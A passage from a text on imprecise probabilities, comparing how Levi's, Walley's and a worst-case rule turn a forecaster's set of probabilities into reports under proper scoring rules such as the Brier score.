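| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 or 0.6, nothing between | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |

Levi's rule recovers her probabilities exactly, even if there are gaps between them, because each one is the best report under some distribution in her set. Walley's rule fills in the gaps. The worst-case rule reduces every set to one number, the one nearest to 0.5, because reporting 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. A different proper score would give a different number. With one that Schervish and colleagues use as an example, the safe report is about 0.577, so someone with a range of 0.5 to 0.7 would report 0.577 instead of 0.5.

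A forecaster who follows Levi's rule can therefore reveal her whole range without anyone having to score it. But the score applies only to single numbers, so it gives her no reason to list every number inside her range, only a reason to leave out those outside it. The list also has exact ends, so she must still say whether 0.499 belongs on it.
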